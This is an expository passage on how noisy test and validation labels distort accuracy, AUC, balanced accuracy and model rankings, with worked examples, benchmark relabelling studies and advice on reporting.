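Test labels usually come from the same process as training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. Accuracy on a noisy test set measures agreement with the recorded labels, so a model scores higher if it repeats the labellers' mistakes. In the four-group example, suppose that 80% of group D's labels flip in the test set too. The Bayes classifier agrees with 98%, 60%, 60% and 21.2% of the recorded labels in the four groups, or 59.8% overall. A rule that copies the labellers and predicts class 0 in D agrees with 78.8% of the labels there and 74.2% overall. On clean labels, the Bayes classifier is right 79% of the time and the copying rule 55%. The noisy test set therefore ranks the two in the wrong order, and a larger test set with the same noise would make that ranking look more certain.

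### Which kinds of noise reverse a ranking

Uniform noise keeps models in the right order on average, with two classes or more. A correct prediction matches the recorded label with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong one matches it with probability ε/(K − 1). A model with clean accuracy a therefore has an expected score of

(1 − ε) a + (ε/(K − 1)) (1 − a),

which rises with a as long as ε is below the tipping point. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the Bayes classifier scores 67.4% and the copying rule 53%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 14.4, and detecting a small difference between two models takes about 2.8 times as many test items as with clean labels.

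Uneven label noise can reverse the ranking of two models even when the right label is the most common one at every x. Suppose half of the photographs in a two-class test set are sharp, with 2% of their labels flipped, and half are blurred, with 38% flipped. A perfect classifier scores 80%. As in the earlier example with these flip rates, each percentage point of error lowers the score by 0.96 points if the photographs are sharp and by only 0.24 if they are blurred. A model with 90% clean accuracy whose errors are all on sharp photographs therefore scores 80 − 9.6 = 70.4%, while a model with 70% clean accuracy whose errors are all on blurred photographs scores 80 − 7.2 = 72.8%.

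In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) assumed class-conditional noise, classes that do not overlap, and a right label that is the most common one in every class. They proved that the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels is then also perfect on clean ones. Any other classifier's clean error is at most the gap between its noisy accuracy and that maximum, divided by a margin. The margin is the smallest difference, across classes, between the probability of the right label and that of the most common wrong label.

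The guarantee covers the best classifier but not the ranking of the others. For example, if two classes are equally common and labels flip with probability 0.4 in class 1 and never in class 0, the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels is 80%, and the true label is always more probable than the other by at least 0.2. A model that is wrong on 5% of the data, all in class 0, scores 75%, while a model that is wrong on 20%, all in class 1, scores 76%.

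### Rankings on real benchmarks

Correcting test labels has changed some published rankings very little and others a lot. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten datasets, and found that correcting them left the models in the same order. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared model rankings before and after correction on a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.90, so about 5% of pairs swapped.

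Correcting test labels can change many individual results while barely changing overall accuracy. One model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% with corrected labels. But it gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because the original labels had named classes that were not in the pictures. Corrections also changed a conclusion about 22 models that match images with text. Their accuracy on ImageNet-Hard went from 3.7 points below what their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict to 2.1 points above it.

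Rankings moved much more on BIRD, a test of systems that turn questions into database queries, where the label is a reference query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) evaluated 16 systems on part of the development set before and after correcting it. The average system gained 16.4 correct answers, lost 8.0, and moved five places in the ranking. Some systems moved as many as nine places in either direction, and two near the top fell sharply.

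*SALUS* (2026) puts the error rate of the whole development set at 37%. The official ranking uses a separate, hidden test set, whose label quality is not publicly known. For the top 30 systems, Kendall's τ between the development-set ranking and the official one was 0.664, so the two rankings ordered about one pair in six differently. *SALUS* advises caution about small differences at the top of either ranking.

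### Choosing a model on noisy validation data

Developers also use held-out labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping when accuracy on held-out noisy labels begins to fall. In its experiments, this accuracy tracked accuracy on clean labels under the usual kinds of simulated noise, for networks trained with noise-resistant losses.

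*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested the practice on clinical labels, with mixed results. It reports each method's clean test accuracy at the best epoch, at the epoch that noisy validation data would select, and averaged over the last epochs. On tissue images with half the labels flipped uniformly, ordinary training reached 93.8% at the best epoch, 93.0% at the selected epoch and 52.3% over the last epochs, so noisy validation avoided nearly all the accuracy loss from training to the end. On chest X-rays whose training labels were extracted from radiology reports by a program, the corresponding figures were 43.1%, 34.3% and 37.1%, so noisy validation chose a worse model than training to the end.

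The theory for class-conditional noise is also weaker than it first appears. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is at most a 1% chance that a model's score overstates its expected accuracy on such labels by more than 4.8 points. But in the example where the smallest lead is 0.2, a 4.8-point shortfall on noisy labels can mean an error of up to 24% on clean labels.

### Cut-offs, balanced accuracy and ranking

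Some measures tolerate uneven noise better than others. Menon and colleagues showed that when labels in both classes flip at the same rate ρ(x), noise moves a cut-off of t on the probability of class 1 to t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). Only a cut-off of one half, the best one for ordinary accuracy, stays the same. The best cut-off for balanced accuracy is the share of class 1 in the population, so noise moves it unless that share is one half. Noise also usually moves the best cut-off for the F-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the model flags.

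Suppose that half of a hospital's patients come for routine checks and 2% of them have a disease, while the other half come by referral and 30% have it. The labels of routine patients flip 40% of the time, in both directions, and those of referred patients never do. The recorded disease rates are then 40.4% and 30%. A rule that flags the referred patients competes with one that flags the routine patients:

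| Measure | Clean labels, flag referred | Clean labels, flag routine | Recorded labels, flag referred | Recorded labels, flag routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| F-score | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Both measures favour the wrong rule on the recorded labels. The best rule for ordinary accuracy flags nobody with either set of labels, so the noise doesn't change which rule is best, but that rule is useless for finding patients.

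Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a random case of class 1 gets a higher score than a random case of class 0. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the best ranking stays the best under noisy labels whenever η̃(x) puts cases in the same order as η(x). Boundary-consistent noise, which is strongest where the classes are equally likely, preserves this order. The hospital's noise is instead strongest where the clean labels are most certain, and it lowers the AUC of ranking referred patients first from 0.76 to 0.44. If the referred patients' labels had flipped instead, the recorded rates would be 2% and 46%, in the right order, and that ranking's AUC would be 0.80.

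Even then, a small shortfall in AUC on noisy labels can hide a larger one on clean labels. Menon and colleagues bound the clean shortfall by the noisy one times

(π̃(1 − π̃)/(π(1 − π))) × 1/(1 − 2ρ_max),

where π and π̃ are the shares of class 1 among clean and recorded labels, and 2ρ_max is the highest sum of the two flip rates at any x. With flips among the referred patients, the factor is 1.36 × 5, or about 6.8. A model that is 0.01 below the best AUC on the recorded labels could be 0.07 below it on clean ones, so two imperfect models can still swap places.

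Class-conditional noise distorts these measures much less. It shrinks every model's AUC shortfall by the same factor, so the models' ranking does not change. The same holds for balanced accuracy. In the earlier pair, the worse model had the higher ordinary accuracy on noisy labels, but balanced accuracy on the same labels is 82% for the better model and 71% for the worse one.

### How benchmarks simulate feature-dependent noise

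Researchers who want clean test labels and a known noise rate usually start from a clean dataset and add errors to the training part. There are several ways to make those errors depend on the features:

- Chen and colleagues, in the work that tested Clothing1M, flip the images that a network finds hardest.
- A common generator, which Xia and colleagues used to test their part-dependent matrices, multiplies each image's features by randomly drawn vectors to decide which wrong class it gets. The directions are arbitrary, so similar images tend to get the same wrong label, but not necessarily one that a person would choose.
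- *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* replaces the random directions with a network's predictions. If the network gives a benign mole probabilities of 0.7 for benign, 0.2 for melanoma and 0.1 for another lesion, the method removes the true class and rescales the rest to 2/3 and 1/3. With a flip rate of 0.5, the mole becomes "melanoma" with probability 0.33.
- Gu and colleagues take the labels from a varied pool of imperfect classifiers.

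The medical benchmark paper describes its label-noise generator as using the network's uncertainty, but the algorithm draws each image's flip rate from a normal distribution around the target rate, regardless of the image's features. The features affect only which wrong label an image gets. Blurred and sharp images are therefore equally likely to be mislabeled, so this benchmark cannot test whether a method copes with labels that are less reliable near a class boundary.

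How label errors arise affects how much harm they do. Gu and colleagues compared labels produced by classifiers with uniform flips at the same error rate. On two-class tasks, most methods did worse with the classifiers' labels, which Gu and colleagues attribute to errors gathering near the class boundary. On CIFAR-100, most methods did better with them, because the classifiers mainly confused similar classes, such as two mammals, while uniform flips also turn mammals into vehicles. With the classifiers' labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, methods designed for noisy labels usually beat ordinary training by less than they did under uniform flips. On ImageNet, none of them was clearly better than ordinary training.

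The medical benchmark shows how much results on simulated label errors can differ from results on real ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over the last epochs of training, on tissue images with 50% simulated errors and on three datasets with real errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain retinal photographs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Method | Tissue, simulated errors | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
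|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| Co-Teaching | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |

Co-Teaching beats ordinary training by 30 points on the simulated errors but does worse on all three real datasets. The datasets also differ in class balance, since the tissue classes used in the simulation are nearly balanced and the real datasets have rare classes. In a separate test on skin images, Co-Teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training. It also needs to know the noise rate, which is known in a simulation but not in a clinic.

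### A benchmark that degrades the inputs

Islam and colleagues have classifiers label degraded inputs, which lets them control the cause of the errors instead of the quality of the labellers. Each setting uses one kind of damage, such as blur, fog or missing values, at one of three severities. The training label is the answer of one classifier drawn at random from a fixed pool of four or five. The benchmark has 90 settings: 45 for CIFAR-10, 30 for handwritten digits and 15 for Adult, a table of census records. Noise rates run from 8.3% to 75.0% on CIFAR-10, 5.9% to 71.5% on the digits and 14.7% to 26.3% on Adult.

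Degrading images more strongly does not always make the label noise depend more on the individual image. On CIFAR-10, the variation in flip rates within a class usually grew at first as degradation increased, then levelled off or fell, because badly degraded images all got similar answers.

To see whether the cause of the errors changes which method looks best, they trained three methods on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from different sources. Accuracy is on clean test labels:

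| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, original photographs | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers, original photographs | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect classifiers, original photographs | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
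| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Heavy pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

The methods rank in the same order for both kinds of error up to about 20% noise. Near 48% noise, Co-Teaching ranks first on the older benchmark and last on the new one. Under random pixel noise, the share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" were frogs. Co-Teaching treats such consistent errors as correct, as it does the extra "cat" labels under low contrast.

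Some errors could come from photographs that were ambiguous before they were damaged. Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the photographs that every classifier had labelled correctly when undamaged. Co-Teaching still did worse than ordinary training, scoring 46.4% against 58.7% under random pixel noise.

A different pool of classifiers might have labeled the damaged images as something other than frogs, and the comparison of methods covers only CIFAR-10. DivideMix also scores about 15 points below ordinary training at 11% noise. This suggests that its settings did not suit the experiment, so its rank is less informative than Co-Teaching's.

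### When the noise-maker resembles the model being tested

When a network generates the label errors, they reflect its weaknesses, which a similar network probably shares. Chen and colleagues use the same network and training settings in all their experiments, presumably also for the network that chose the errors. If so, their wrong labels are the ones the tested network is most likely to predict. Human errors would probably match the network's weaknesses less closely, since the classifiers' confidence in Singh and Pakrashi's study correlated only weakly with human disagreement.

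Using a network to choose simulated label errors can distort a comparison in either direction. Errors matched to the network are harder for it to resist, which exaggerates the harm. The test may also favour or penalise SEAL, Chen and colleagues' method, because SEAL and their error generator both average a network's predictions over training. Their results change with the source of the noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% simulated errors, SEAL beat a noise-resistant loss called DMI by 82.98% to 77.81%. On the sellers' labels of Clothing1M, DMI beat SEAL by 72.27% to 70.63%.

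The medical benchmark has a different kind of overlap, because its generator trains on the same clean test set that is later used to evaluate the methods. The generator removes the true class before it picks a wrong label, so the test labels do not leak directly, but the wrong labels still reflect which classes look alike in the test images. Training the generator on a separate clean set would avoid this.

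Gu and colleagues' design reduces the overlap by training many classifiers on separate data. Another way is to have a different type of model make the errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used a language model to mislabel items in networks of linked data, and repeated the process ten times. Unlike random flips, the language model repeatedly mislabelled the same items, and the classifier was less certain about those items. Some items therefore seem to be hard for different kinds of models, so a new noise-maker is a useful check but can't replace human labels. A claim that one method beats another is more convincing if it holds for at least two unrelated noise-makers and for flips that have the same average T but don't depend on the features.

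### What to report

The most useful addition is a small test set with expert labels. If two models disagree on 10% of items, a random sample of 500 items gives a standard error of about 1.4 points on the difference in accuracy, enough to detect a gap of three points but not a gap of one. In a two-class task, relabeling only the items on which the models disagree is more efficient, since the others cannot affect the comparison. If one model is right on about 60 of 100 such items, drawn at random, the estimated difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1. In the four-group example, the Bayes classifier and the copying rule disagree only in group D, so a handful of true labels there would show which is more accurate. Relabeling only the disagreements does not measure either model's overall accuracy.

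Relabelling only the items that models flag takes less work but is less neutral. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models flagged 363 doubtful test items in a task where systems choose the meaning of a word in context. Human reviewers made the final decisions and changed 211 labels, which turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Human review prevents the models from grading their own answers, but errors that the whole panel shares stay in the test set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the models that checked labels missed about a third of the errors that a human found, and on another difficult image set they missed almost all of them.

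Expert labels also involve choices about doubtful cases. For the CheXpert test set, eight radiologists could mark a finding "uncertain likely", which the benchmark counted as present. But in the training labels, it counted every uncertain finding as absent. Part of a model's apparent error may therefore come from the difference between the two rules.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure in one part of the data, so it helps to report accuracy separately where labels are reliable and where they are not. The split has to come from something other than the models under test, such as image quality or disagreement among annotators. A split by difficulty alone would miss a group like the construction cranes, whose clear photographs have wrong labels. The highest possible score also differs between regions. No classifier can exceed 60% in groups B and C, but 60% would be a poor score in A or D. Accuracy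 by class is also worth reporting, because overall accuracy can hide a failure on some classes. On DRTiD, a method called DISC had an overall accuracy of 45.2%, close to the 46.4% of ordinary training, but was right almost only on images of one class.

If experts do not agree on a single answer, one option is to accept several. *Hard or Mislabeled?* points out that adding answers while keeping the original label still gives models credit for matching original labels that are wrong. Another option is to compare the model's probabilities with the distribution of votes, such as the roughly 50 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment offensive. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 make the same prediction, so they have the same accuracy. Their average cross-entropy against the votes differs, at 0.67 for the 0.6 model and 1.85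 for the 0.99 model.

The choice of score matters when there are few votes. Cross-entropy uses the vote shares only as weights, so even one vote per item ranks models correctly on average. Total variation distance can rank them wrongly even on average. With one vote on this comment, a model that predicts q has an expected distance of 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a falsely certain model scores best. With five votes, even a model that predicts exactly 0.6 has an average distance of 0.17.

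Scoring a model by its agreement with the votes also rewards it for predicting slips and shared mistakes, because votes estimate η̃(x), not η(x). A model can match one group of annotators closely but be far from another, so the score should be reported with a description of who voted.
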